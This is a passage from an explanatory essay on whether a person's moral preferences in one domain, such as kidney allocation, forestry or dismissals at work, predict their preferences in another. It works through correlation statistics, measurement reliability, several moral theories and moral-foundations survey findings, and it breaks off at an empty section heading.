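# Do a Person's Moral Preferences in One Domain Predict Their Preferences in Another?

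## What it would mean for one moral preference to predict another

A moral preference is a person's judgment about what ought to be done, or about which of two options is morally better. People form these preferences in many domains, which are areas of life with their own typical moral questions, such as medicine, the environment or the workplace. Moral psychologists have long wanted to know how well they can guess someone's preferences in one domain from that person's preferences in another. The question now also matters in practice because engineers train AI systems on people's moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that these engineers almost always survey each person only once.

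Ruth, an imagined person, thinks a hospital must not pass over the patient at the head of the kidney queue in favor of a younger one who would live longer with the organ. She accepts, with some regret, that a town may cut down an old wood and spend the timber money on insulating homes. She also thinks a firm must not dismiss two long-serving employees so that it can afford to hire five new ones. If a stranger heard only her view on the kidney and had to guess the other two, how well the stranger did would depend on what counts as a good guess. Researchers who write about moral consistency have at least three different standards in mind.

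### Verdict, rank and weights

The simplest test is whether Ruth gives the same verdict every time, and she fails it because she refuses the trade over kidneys and jobs but accepts it over the wood. But somebody has to decide what counts as "the same verdict" when the questions differ. Instead of coding her answers by whether she refuses the trade, another researcher might code them by whether she protects particular people who already have a claim. Nobody has such a claim in the question about the wood, so that question drops out and Ruth looks perfectly consistent.

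A person's answer can also be predictable just because almost everyone gives the same one. Boerstler and colleagues asked 82 people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited seven years instead of one, would be able to work longer hours and had a healthier weight. That patient got 99.5% of the choices. Someone who knew nothing about a participant could predict their answer to that question, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the participant's other views helped. Testing whether they help requires a question that divides people. When one patient would gain ten years, had waited five and supported an elderly relative, while the other would gain twenty, had waited three and supported nobody, the choices split 53 to 47.

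A different claim is that people keep a similar rank from one domain to another. If we ranked a thousand people by how firmly they refuse the kidney trade, and again by how firmly they refuse to fell the wood, Ruth may be near the strict end both times even though she said no to one and yes to the other, provided most people would fell the wood more willingly than she would. Personality psychologists call this relative consistency, as opposed to absolute consistency. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, uses talkativeness as an example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the most talkative guest is probably also the most talkative person in the line.

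The third claim is about reasons: Ruth gives the same weight to the same considerations wherever they turn up. Researchers can't observe weights directly, so they estimate them from choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with kidney patients who differed on eight features, among them years of life gained, number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each participant judged 60 pairs per session, and the researchers then looked for the weights that best reproduced that participant's choices under the rule

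ln [ P(choose A) / P(choose B) ] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

where A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight the participant puts on that feature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone's weight is 0.1 per year of life and 0.3 per child. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has two more children. The sum is 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, which makes the odds about 1.5 to 1 for patient A, or a 60% chance. The closer the sum is to zero, the harder the case is for that person.

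Another way to measure a person's weights is to see how much their judgment shifts when a harm is active instead of passive, direct instead of indirect, or a means instead of a by-product. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* reports five studies and a meta-analysis that measured these shifts in 1,218 people, who judged cases where harming someone produces the best outcome.

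Stable weights would be the most useful thing for a predictor to know, since in principle they yield an answer to a question the person has never faced. They are also the hardest thing to carry from one domain to another, because someone has to decide which considerations correspond, and a different decision may give a different result. "Years on the waiting list," for example, has no exact counterpart in a forest. It may be an instance of something broader, like a prior claim, which long-serving employees also have. If prior claims are what move Ruth, then her three answers follow from one steady weight, and she let the wood go because no such claim was involved. Since the same weights can produce different verdicts, and different weights the same verdict, evidence that a person's verdicts match across domains shouldn't be treated as evidence that their weights do, or the reverse.

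### From a correlation to a guess about one person

Most research on this question reports correlations, which measure how closely people's positions relative to others in one domain match their positions in the other. To compute a correlation, a researcher first converts each person's score in each domain to its distance from that domain's average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The correlation, r, is the average product of each person's two converted scores. The product is positive for people who are above average in both domains or below average in both, and negative for people who are above average in one and below in the other. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

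Each score is a person's distance from the domain's average, so the averages don't affect the correlation. If everyone became equally more willing to fell forests, many verdicts would reverse, but the correlation between the medical and environmental scores would stay the same.

An r of 0.2 or 0.5 means little to most people until they turn it into a rate of correct guesses. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out how. Assume that the two measures follow a joint normal distribution (each has the familiar bell curve, and their relationship is linear). Then the chance that a person falls on the same side of the median in both domains is

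1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula has a neat geometric origin. Write the second score as r times the first plus an independent random part, scaled to keep the spread the same. Plot the first score against the random part and the cloud of people is round, so every direction from the center is equally likely. The directions in which both scores are above the median fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). The directions in which both are below fill another angle of the same size. Add the two, divide by the full circle of 2π, and the formula comes out.

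| Correlation between domains | Same side of the median in both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

Suppose the correlation between medical and environmental strictness is 0.2, and the stranger guesses that everyone who is stricter than the median about kidneys is also stricter than the median about woods. The stranger will be right about 56 people in 100, compared with 50 for coin tosses. This small advantage is easy to detect across thousands of survey respondents, and it may reflect a real connection between moral views, but it is close to useless for guessing what Ruth thinks. If the correlation is 0.8, the guess is good, though still wrong for one person in five.

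Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, gives another way to read the same percentage. Karl Pearson's nineteenth-century correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons converts to 63%, meaning that if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

The Norton chapter converts a correlation of 0.40 into 70% accuracy, in effect by adding half the correlation to 50%. That is correct when both measures are yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers and the correlation is between those answers. When the 0.40 comes from graded scales that are later split at the median, the correct figure is 63%. Moral surveys mostly use graded scales, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one. However, it assumes that answers follow a normal curve, which is only an approximation because real answers often pile up at "never"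 or "always".

It is also easier to predict which side of the median someone falls on than to predict whether they are near the top. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, extended the calculation to other cut-offs, using two American aptitude tests that correlate at 0.767. Among people who score above 22 on the college admissions test, a little over the national average, 83% are in the top half on the military test, but only 43% are in its top fifth. Much the same would hold for moral views. Knowing that Ruth is on the strict side about medicine would be more useful for predicting whether she leans strict on the environment than whether she is one of the few who would never fell a tree.

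### Why unreliable answers lower correlations

People don't always give the same answer twice. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants saw certain pairs repeatedly in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88% of the time on pairs that divided people. A single answer is therefore least reliable on the questions that distinguish people from one another.

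Psychologists measure this kind of steadiness with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same questions on two occasions. In the standard theory, each score is the sum of a true score and random error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If a correlation between two domains rests on noisy scores, the noise pulls it toward zero, by a known amount:

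observed r = true r × √(reliability in domain 1 × reliability in domain 2)

Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.20 between medical and environmental judgments, and each measure has a reliability of 0.66, a realistic figure for hypothetical choices about harming one person to save several. To correct for measurement error, we divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That square root is 0.66, so the corrected correlation is 0.20 / 0.66, or about 0.30. By the same-side formula, the correction raises the chance that a stranger falls on the same side in both domains from 56% to 60%.

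By the same equation, those reliabilities limit the observed correlation to 0.66, even if people's underlying views in the two domains are perfectly correlated. At that limit, about 73% of people would fall on the same side of the median in both domains. It is therefore fairer to compare an observed correlation of 0.20 with 0.66 than with 1.

I would not lean on the corrected figure too hard, though.

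The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities used. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.25 if both reliabilities are 0.80, and 0.40 if both are 0.50. In *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.96 with one published reliability and 0.83 with another, and the paper warns against reading either as a close estimate of the true value. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two domains are unrelated. If Ruth fills in both questionnaires in the same bad mood, or tends to tick the high end of any scale, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.66 inflates it further.

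The corrected number describes people's underlying leanings, free of noise. Someone who has one noisy medical score and wants to guess Ruth's next answer about a wood has to use the uncorrected 0.20. Asking more questions in each domain and averaging the answers helps, since random errors tend to cancel.

The reliability of a measure of moral judgment depends on how much people differ from one another, as well as on how steady each person is. Krajcsi notes that the same test can be less reliable among university students than among everyone their age, because students resemble one another more. The near-unanimous kidney pairs are an extreme case. Participants hardly ever changed their answers, but they differed so little from one another that the retest correlation could still be low. A low correlation on that kind of question doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's answers are unstable.

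People may also change an answer because they have changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions, and measured changes in answers to repeated pairs separately from changes in the weights they estimated for each session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to fluctuate at random. A retest correlation doesn't separate these two kinds of change, and the correction formula treats both as noise, which is wrong for someone who has reconsidered.

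### Dividing up the differences

A correlation compares two domains at a time, so to compare many at once we can use variance decomposition, which divides the differences among all the answers into parts due to the person, the domain, and the particular pairing of person and domain. Here are scores for Ruth and two other imagined people, from 0 (accepts the trade readily) to 10 (refuses it outright).

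| | Medicine | Environment | Workplace | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Jan | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Domain's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Ruth's average score across all domains is 6, which is 2 points stricter than the general average of 4. The average score on the environment is also 4. From those facts alone, we would expect Ruth to score 6 on the environment and refuse to cut down the wood, but she scores 4. The 2-point gap is specific to Ruth's views on the environment, because neither her overall strictness nor the domain's average explains it.

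Doing this for all nine cells, squaring the parts and adding them up gives a total of 48. Differences between people account for 24, or half of the variation in the table. Differences between domains account for 6, or an eighth, and the particular pairings of person and domain account for the remaining 18, or three eighths.

In *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) explain what it would mean for each part to be large. If the person part dominates, some people moralize more than others, whatever the subject. If the domain part dominates, a society broadly agrees on which subjects are moral ones. If the pairing part is large, each person has their own pattern of which subjects they moralize. In their surveys on data-gathering technologies, the pairing part was the largest of the three.

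The person part is the useful one for prediction. In a large survey with similar spread in each domain, the expected correlation between two domains picked at random is roughly the person part divided by the sum of the person part, the pairing part and the noise. The domain part drops out because differences between the domains' averages don't affect a correlation. If people account for 20% of the variance, domains for 20%, and pairings and noise for the other 60%, the expected correlation is 20/80, or 0.25, and the stranger's guess is right 58% of the time. A survey that asks each question once can't separate noise from the pairing part. Ruth's leniency about the wood might be a settled view, or it might be gone by next week. Researchers can separate the two only by repeating questions or asking several in each domain.

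### Three uses of the word "domain"

Researchers differ on what the columns of such a table represent. Kodapanakkal and colleagues treat each domain as a topic, and their six include healthcare, banking, employment and criminal investigations. But all six concern big-data technology, so they are much more alike than kidneys and forests, and agreement among them is a less demanding test.

Other psychologists use "domain" to mean a type of moral concern. Moral foundations theory, for instance, lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A single decision about a kidney can involve several of these, and fairness comes up in hospitals, forests and offices alike, so a correlation between people's care and fairness scores doesn't show whether their medical views predict their environmental ones. In studies of conduct, "domain" often means a setting, such as home, the office or the street,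 where the same person may face the same temptation among different people and rules. From here on, "domain" mainly means a topic or a setting, and types of moral concern are called concerns or foundations.

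## Why a consistent person may still judge differently in different domains

Ruth objects to a hospital passing over the patient at the head of the kidney queue, but she would let a town cut down an old wood. This would puzzle theorists who think a person judges the same way in every part of life, but not those who think different goods call for different rules. Few of these theorists wrote about correlations, and several were describing how people ought to judge rather than how they do, so turning their theories into predictions takes some interpretation.

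### One way of judging for everything

Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who dominated the study of moral development from the 1960s to the 1980s, made the strongest claim for consistency. He thought people move through up to six stages of moral reasoning in a fixed order. At the first stage they reason about avoiding punishment, and at the last, which few people reach, they reason from universal principles. He called each stage a "structured whole", meaning that a person at that stage reasons the same way about every topic. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their answers, because people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal.

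His theory therefore predicts that stage scores for medicine and for the workplace correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow, while verdicts in the two domains needn't correlate at all. It would be strong evidence against the theory if many people reliably appealed to law and order in medical cases and to personal advantage in workplace cases. A low correlation between stage scores would be weaker evidence, because it could also arise if nearly all the adults in the sample reasoned at the same stage, leaving little variation in their scores.

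Other psychologists look for consistency in people's goals. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and that a person ranks by importance. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Universalism, one of Schwartz's ten values, covers the welfare of all people and of nature, so someone who ranks it high should lean toward protecting both strangers and forests.

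In Schwartz's theory, most choices serve some values at the expense of others, and each value counts according to how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the choice. A person with stable values may therefore reach different verdicts in different domains. In *Understanding values*, a short restatement of the theory, Schwartz adds that people pursue competing values "through different acts, at different times, and in different settings". If the theory is right, a person's ranking of values should stay the same across domains, and verdicts in two domains should correlate to the extent that the same values are relevant to both. A ranking that changed between domains would be evidence against the theory, for example if people put universalism above achievement when they think about hospitals but below it when they think about offices.

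This is also why Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer someone's values from one or two opinions. A person might name free speech as the country's most important goal out of tolerance, or because they belong to an intolerant fringe group and fear the government. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorted people into materialists and post-materialists by using four national goals, including "fighting rising prices". Replacing that goal with "creating more jobs" classifies more people as materialists when unemployment is high. Schwartz argues that to infer values from opinions, researchers must ask many questions across many domains and look for consistency, which they may not find.

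Ethical theories with a single principle seem to allow the least difference between domains. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, should accept the kidney trade, the felling and the dismissals whenever the gains outweigh the losses. If people differ in how strongly this principle attracts them, then willingness to trade should correlate positively between every pair of domains. If someone reliably accepts a trade in one domain but refuses an equally beneficial one in another, that would be evidence that they don't judge this way.

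But even convinced utilitarians may not use the principle of utility to make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) separates standards, which explain why an act is right, from guides, which people follow from day to day. Its example of a standard is "buy low and sell high", which defines success on the stock market but is useless as advice. Its example of a guide is "have a diversified portfolio", which is useful advice. Most utilitarian philosophers follow John Stuart Mill in treating the principle of utility as a standard and everyday moral rules as the guides. A utilitarian of this kind might think that hospitals do the most good by sticking to the queue and that forestry departments do the most good by adding up costs and benefits. Their verdicts would look like Ruth's, although they hold only one basic principle.

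### A different rule for each good

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each social good should be distributed by its own rule, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. On this view, someone who wants kidneys allocated by need and timber by price is following their society's understanding of those goods. If most people judge like that, a variance decomposition should show large differences between domains and small differences between people. Any disagreements should be about particular goods, so a person's position on one good should do little to predict their position on another.

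The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that the shared understandings exist. In his review of the book in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that even people who want some medical care for everyone disagree about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants. Walzer replied in a later issue that people within one tradition can interpret a shared meaning differently. People who argue about affirmative action, for instance, all appeal to the idea that offices should go to talented people.

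Prediction depends less on whether people disagree than on whether the same people take the same side in each domain. If the Americans who would leave medicine to the market are also the ones who would leave schooling and kidneys to it, they are applying the same rule to all three goods, and Walzer's separate spheres describe them badly. This pattern would undermine the idea that people judge each good by a meaning they share with their neighbors, though it wouldn't refute Walzer's view of what justice requires.

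The anthropologist Alan Fiske also expects different rules in different places, but only four of them. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, describe four models that people use to organize relationships:

- In communal sharing, members of a group hold things in common and nobody keeps accounts.
- In authority ranking, people have higher or lower places, and the higher place takes precedence.
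- In equality matching, people take turns or return favors until they are even.
- In market pricing, people compare unlike things by ratios, such as prices and wages.

Each model allows certain comparisons and makes others seem strange. Suppose a newcomer to a car pool offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her Mercedes is more comfortable than the other cars. People weigh comfort against money whenever they buy a car, so the comparison isn't hard to make. Her offer still seems rude, because members of a car pool expect to take equal turns and she is asking to drive less in exchange for a more comfortable ride.

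A model doesn't include rules for when to apply it. People mostly learn those from their culture, and when they face something new, they look for a familiar case that resembles it. Someone who sees the kidney list as a queue will think about whose turn it is, while someone who sees it as a budget will think about the years of life gained per organ. Knowing what an unfamiliar problem reminds Ruth of would help predict her view of it.

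In this theory, political ideologies are largely preferences for applying one model widely. Libertarians extend market pricing to many domains, and Greens extend communal sharing to other species. Correlations between a person's preferences in different domains should therefore be high among committed activists and low among ordinary citizens. Fiske and Tetlock note that ordinary citizens show little consistency across policy issues. Correlations should also be higher between domains that a person organizes by the same model than between domains the person organizes by different models. If researchers sorted domains this way in advance and found no such difference, the four models would be of little help in predicting people's preferences.

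### Fixed duties and shifting reasons

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930, thought that several basic duties apply everywhere, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties because each counts in favor of an act but another may outweigh it. When these duties conflict, a person has to study the situation until they reach what Ross called "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty matters most (quoted in *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*).

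Ross kept the list of considerations fixed but gave no formula for combining them. A promise should therefore count in favor of keeping it in a hospital just as it does in an office, but a person's final verdicts in the two settings could correlate strongly or hardly at all. To refute Ross, researchers would have to estimate the effect of each consideration separately and find one that changed direction between domains, because any correlation between verdicts is consistent with his view.

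Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks such reversals are always possible. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the company and the mood. Particularists say the same about moral considerations. If they are right about how people judge, even a careful person may weigh the same consideration differently in two domains, and preferences based on it could be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated across those domains.

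Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of the same name, compares how predictable two people are: Gerry, who follows moral principles, and Patty, a particularist who assesses the reasons in each case. Dancy argues that we can rely on Patty because she generally gets things right, just as we rely on people to act sensibly without principles of rationality. Chappell replies that it is still easier to work out what follows from Gerry's principles. Dancy's argument also works best when the observer already agrees with Patty about what is right, so it helps little with questions that divide people.

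Generalists, who think morality does rest on principles, also reply that even if reasons depend on context, the dependence may follow rules. A person might count extra years of life in a patient's favor except when doing so means jumping the queue. A researcher could discover that exception and apply it to a new case, but would need many more answers from the person. A simple model of the kidney choices that Keswani and colleagues studied has eight weights, one for each feature. If any feature can alter the effect of any other, the researcher must also estimate an interaction for each of the 28 pairs of features.

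Dancy's claim is about what is possible, so a consideration that happened to work the same way in every domain wouldn't refute it. But the claim would be much less interesting as a description of how people judge if simple weights learned in one domain predicted a person's answers in another about as well as that person's own earlier answers do.

### How steady people can produce a correlation of one half

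We can calculate how much separation between domains to expect from people who never waver. Suppose that how strictly someone judges the kidney case depends only on their respect for prior claims (a) and their dislike of ranking lives by length (b). Suppose also that how strictly they judge the dismissals depends only on a and their belief that employers owe their staff loyalty (c). People differ in how strongly they feel each concern, but each person feels a given concern equally strongly every time it comes up.

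- Strictness in medicine = a + b
- Strictness in the workplace = a + c

Assume that the three concerns are independent of one another, and that each varies among people by the same amount, with variance v. The variance of each sum is then 2v. The only thing the sums have in common is a, so their covariance (the average product of people's distances from the two averages) is v. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

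r = v / (√2v × √2v) = 1/2

Everyone in this imaginary population is perfectly consistent, yet the side of the median a person falls on in medicine correctly predicts their side in the workplace only 67% of the time. If each measure has a reliability of 0.66, a survey would show a correlation of 0.33, and the prediction would be correct only 61% of the time.

If Ruth's view of the wood depends on her love of old trees and her worry about cold homes, it shares no concern with her view of the kidney case, and the correlation between the two views across the population is 0. More generally, if each verdict is the sum of the same number of independent, equally variable concerns, the correlation equals the fraction of concerns that the domains share. If they share one concern in five, the correlation is 0.2.

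A single concern, held consistently, can even produce a negative correlation. Someone who cares strongly about secure jobs may oppose the dismissals but support the felling, because it employs loggers. If that concern makes people stricter in one domain and more lenient in the other, and each domain also involves one concern of its own, the correlation is −0.5.

The assumption of independence matters because concerns tend to be correlated, and theories such as moral foundations theory are attempts to identify which ones go together. If b and c correlate at 0.4, the correlation between the domains rises from 0.5 to 0.7 without any additional shared concern. We therefore can't tell from the correlation between verdicts how many concerns two domains share.

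The stranger would guess better by measuring the concerns directly. The correlation between *a* alone and strictness in the workplace is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes the guess right 75% of the time. Ruth's respect for prior claims predicts her view of the dismissals better than her kidney verdict does, because the verdict also reflects her dislike of ranking lives, which has nothing to do with jobs.

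### The same values with different facts

People who give everything the same weight can still disagree because they have different beliefs. Suppose two neighbors would both accept felling the wood to prevent at least five early deaths, and the town's advisers forecast that warmer homes will prevent ten. Both neighbors assume that no deaths will be prevented if the forecast is wrong. One thinks the forecast has an 80% chance of being right, so they expect eight deaths to be prevented and accept the felling. The other puts the chance at 20%, so they expect two and refuse. If the second neighbor trusts doctors more than housing forecasts, they may accept a doctor's estimate of how long each kidney patient will live, and so agree with the first neighbor about kidneys.

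Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, tested how much beliefs about an option can change the way a value affects people's judgment of it. They measured the values of 1,724 people and had them read three stories about a choice, with randomly varied details. In one story, a stranger offers a shared car ride. When reviews called the driver "extremely careful", people who cared more about personal safety viewed the ride more favorably (a slope of 0.22). When reviews suggested that he had come from a party and was living on energy drinks, those who cared more about safety viewed it less favorably (a slope of −0.28).

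A neutral version mentioned mostly good reviews and a few bad ones, and its slope was −0.31. Readers apparently assumed that riding with a stranger is risky, so leaving facts out of a scenario may not control what readers believe about it.

In another story, people who cared more about equality and justice were more willing to hire an immigrant who had suffered discrimination (slope 0.46), but less willing when a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment (slope −0.32). This tests the effect of factual beliefs less cleanly, because the accusation adds a new moral issue. Overall, the interaction between values and the version of the story accounted for only 1 to 6% of the remaining differences in people's answers. The experiment compared people who read different versions, and didn't follow anyone from one domain to another. It does show that the same value can move people's judgments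 in opposite directions when they believe different things.

The same mechanism can make people look more consistent than their values are. Someone who distrusts experts may reject both a doctor's estimate of survival and a climate model's forecast of warming, and therefore refuse trades in both medicine and the environment. Across a population, this could produce a positive correlation even if the two domains shared no moral concern.

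### Telling a principled difference from noise

An obvious objection is that this explanation doesn't predict any particular result, because with enough concerns and beliefs to choose from, someone could use it to account for any correlation between −1 and 1.

Dworkin made a similar point against Walzer in The New York Review of Books. The United States pays for some medical care for those most in need and lets the rich buy better care. This practice might reflect a market principle with lapses, a principle of need with lapses, or a more complex principle that justifies exactly the existing mixture. Dworkin asked what could make one of these readings better than the others. Ruth's three answers can also be read in different ways. She may respect prior claims, care more about people than trees, or have answered carelessly.

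The complaint is valid against anyone who picks the concerns after seeing the answers, but it is much weaker against someone who names them first, because most results would then prove that person wrong.

Noise is the easiest rival explanation to check, because it shouldn't recur in the same form when people answer again. Suppose the observed correlation between two domains is 0.20. If noise alone had lowered it from 1, both measures would have a reliability of only about 0.20. If their retest reliabilities are 0.66, most of the gap between 0.20 and 1 must come from something more stable.

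Steady judgments don't show that a person is following a principle, however. Ruth might be lenient about woods because she grew up by the sea and finds trees gloomy, and she would be just as lenient next month.

A better test changes the feature that is supposed to matter. If Ruth's judgments depend on prior claims, she should be more reluctant to fell the wood when a family has gathered fuel there for generations, and more willing to favor the younger kidney patient when both patients joined the list on the same day. Changing the oaks to beeches should make no difference. Researchers could also ask people whether they believe the forecasts in each story, and then compare only those who do. If judgments correlate much more closely across domains in that group, differing beliefs were hiding some of the agreement.

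The most demanding test is to estimate a person's weights from their answers about medicine and the workplace, then write down a prediction for a new case about a wood before asking them. The prediction has to be more accurate than a guess based on what most people say. We can't expect 100% accuracy, because people sometimes answer the same question differently, as they did with the repeated kidney pairs.

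## Surveys of general moral concerns and opinions on particular issues

For decades, survey researchers have run a looser version of this test by asking people how much they care about fairness, authority or purity in general, then checking whether the answers predict their opinions on abortion, immigration or the environment. If one general concern predicts opinions on many unrelated issues, that concern may be what carries over from one domain to another. Political scientists have checked more directly whether a person's opinion on one policy predicts their opinion on another.

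Someone who opposes both abortion and gun control may have a moral concern that leads to both positions, or may have picked up both from the party they vote for. The second explanation hardly applies to preferences about kidneys.

### Five concerns and thirty questions

Most surveys of general concerns use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues have developed since 2004. They think people make most moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In their view, these intuitions evolved because our ancestors kept facing the same few problems, each of which led to a moral concern: they had to protect children (harm to the vulnerable), deal with partners who might cheat (fairness), hold their groups together against rivals (loyalty), live with others above and below them (authority), and avoid rotten food and disease (purity,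 which some researchers call sanctity). According to the theory, everybody is born ready to acquire all five concerns, but upbringing and culture lead people to weigh them differently.

Researchers measure those weights with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). The standard version has 30 items, six for each foundation, in two halves. In one half, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong. "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" is a fairness item, and "whether or not someone was harmed" is a care item. In the other half, they rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn". A person's score for a foundation is the average of its items.

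The best-known result comes from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009). Its four studies found that American liberals endorse care and fairness more than the other three moral foundations, while conservatives endorse all five more equally.

The original questionnaire combines different ideas of fairness into one score, which is a serious weakness for prediction. Two people with the same high score would often choose different patients to receive a kidney if one thinks every patient should have an equal chance and the other thinks patients who have worked and paid taxes all their lives have earned a better one. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) therefore split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). They developed a revised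 questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with people from 25 populations, many of them outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They found that equality and proportionality are separate concerns rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can want merit rewarded and also want less inequality.

Atari and colleagues also had technical reasons for the revision. In many samples, people's answers to the items for a single foundation are less consistent than psychologists usually require. Other researchers had compared a short version of the MFQ across 27 countries and found that people in different countries respond to the items in different patterns, which makes their scores hard to compare. Both problems add error to the foundation scores, which makes any real link with opinions look weaker.

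### From concerns to opinions

*Tracing the threads* (Koleva, Graham and colleagues, 2012) is the largest test of whether foundations predict opinions on particular issues. In two studies with 24,739 participants, the researchers measured the five foundations and opinions on 20 issues in the American "culture war", including abortion, immigration and same-sex marriage. The foundations predicted opinions even after the researchers controlled for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. Purity was an especially strong predictor.

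Controlling for ideology means, roughly, comparing people who place themselves at the same point between left and right. For example, if two people both call themselves slightly conservative, we can expect the one who cares much more about purity to be more opposed to same-sex marriage. So the foundations contain some information about a person that a political label leaves out.

This doesn't show how much information they contain, though, because in a sample of ten thousand people even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant by the usual test. The participants were also volunteers, not a representative sample.

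As with Ruth's views on kidneys and jobs, a person's general concerns predict their opinion on an issue better than their opinions on other issues do, sometimes much better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people's purity scores correlate at 0.4 with their opposition to euthanasia and at 0.4 with their opposition to same-sex marriage. Someone who knows a person's purity score can correctly guess their side of the median on either issue 63% of the time. But if purity is the only thing that connects the two issues, opinions on them correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Someone who knows only the person's opinion on euthanasia will correctly guess their side on same-sex marriage 55% of the time. A general concern can therefore help explain dozens of opinions that barely predict one another.

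*Morality and politics* (Miles and Vaisey, 2015) gives a better idea of how large the connection is. It used a 2012 survey of 1,508 American adults, designed to be nationally representative, to compare 19 moral measures from four theories. The measures included the five foundations, Schwartz's ten values, belief that morality comes from God, belief that right and wrong don't depend on context, and two ideals of parenting (the strict father and the nurturant parent). The linguist George Lakoff thinks these ideals shape people's politics because people picture the nation as a family.

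Together the 19 moral measures explained 33% of the variation in political orientation, which Miles and Vaisey defined as the average of a person's self-rated conservatism and their party affiliation. Gender, race, education, income, age, marital status, religious affiliation and living in the South explained 21%. The 33% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between predicted and actual orientation. By the same-side formula, predictions from all 19 moral scores would place a person on the correct side of the median about 69% of the time, compared with about 65% for predictions from the demographic facts.

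| What the predictor knows | Variation explained | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Demographics and religion | 21% | 65% |
| 19 moral measures | 33% | 69% |

The moral measures are noisy and would probably perform better with more items each. In this survey the care and loyalty scales had internal consistencies of only 0.50 and 0.47, where 1 means that the items agree perfectly. Miles and Vaisey also had to estimate the foundation scores statistically from a second national survey, because participants in their main survey had answered a different foundations scale that worked badly.

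They then checked whether committed partisans were producing the result. Without the 511 people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, the moral measures still explained 24% of the variation, so the connection isn't confined to partisans. Some of the drop would happen even if morality mattered just as much to everyone else, because removing people from both ends of a scale leaves less variation to explain. Political orientation also summarizes many opinions, and half of this measure is party affiliation, so the 69% is for something easier to predict than a person's opinion about a particular wood.

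Miles and Vaisey also looked at individual items, and the results cast some doubt on the idea of a general concern. After they controlled for the other moral scales, care still predicted liberalism, but mostly because of one item, which says that it can never be right to kill a human being. The item about whether someone was harmed, one of the most general care items possible, did not predict it. Similarly, purity's connection with conservatism came from the statement "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural", while two items about disgust made no significant difference. People may well think of particular political issues, such as homosexuality or the death penalty, when they read about unnatural acts or killing. If so, the questionnaire partly predicts opinions on issues from opinions on the same issues.

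Universalism, the value in Schwartz's list that covers people and nature, gives an example closer to Ruth's case. The items about caring for nature and about equal treatment and opportunity predicted liberalism, but the item about listening to people who are different didn't. Someone could score high on the scale because of any of these items, but only the one about nature has much to do with felling a wood.

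### Judging concrete wrongs

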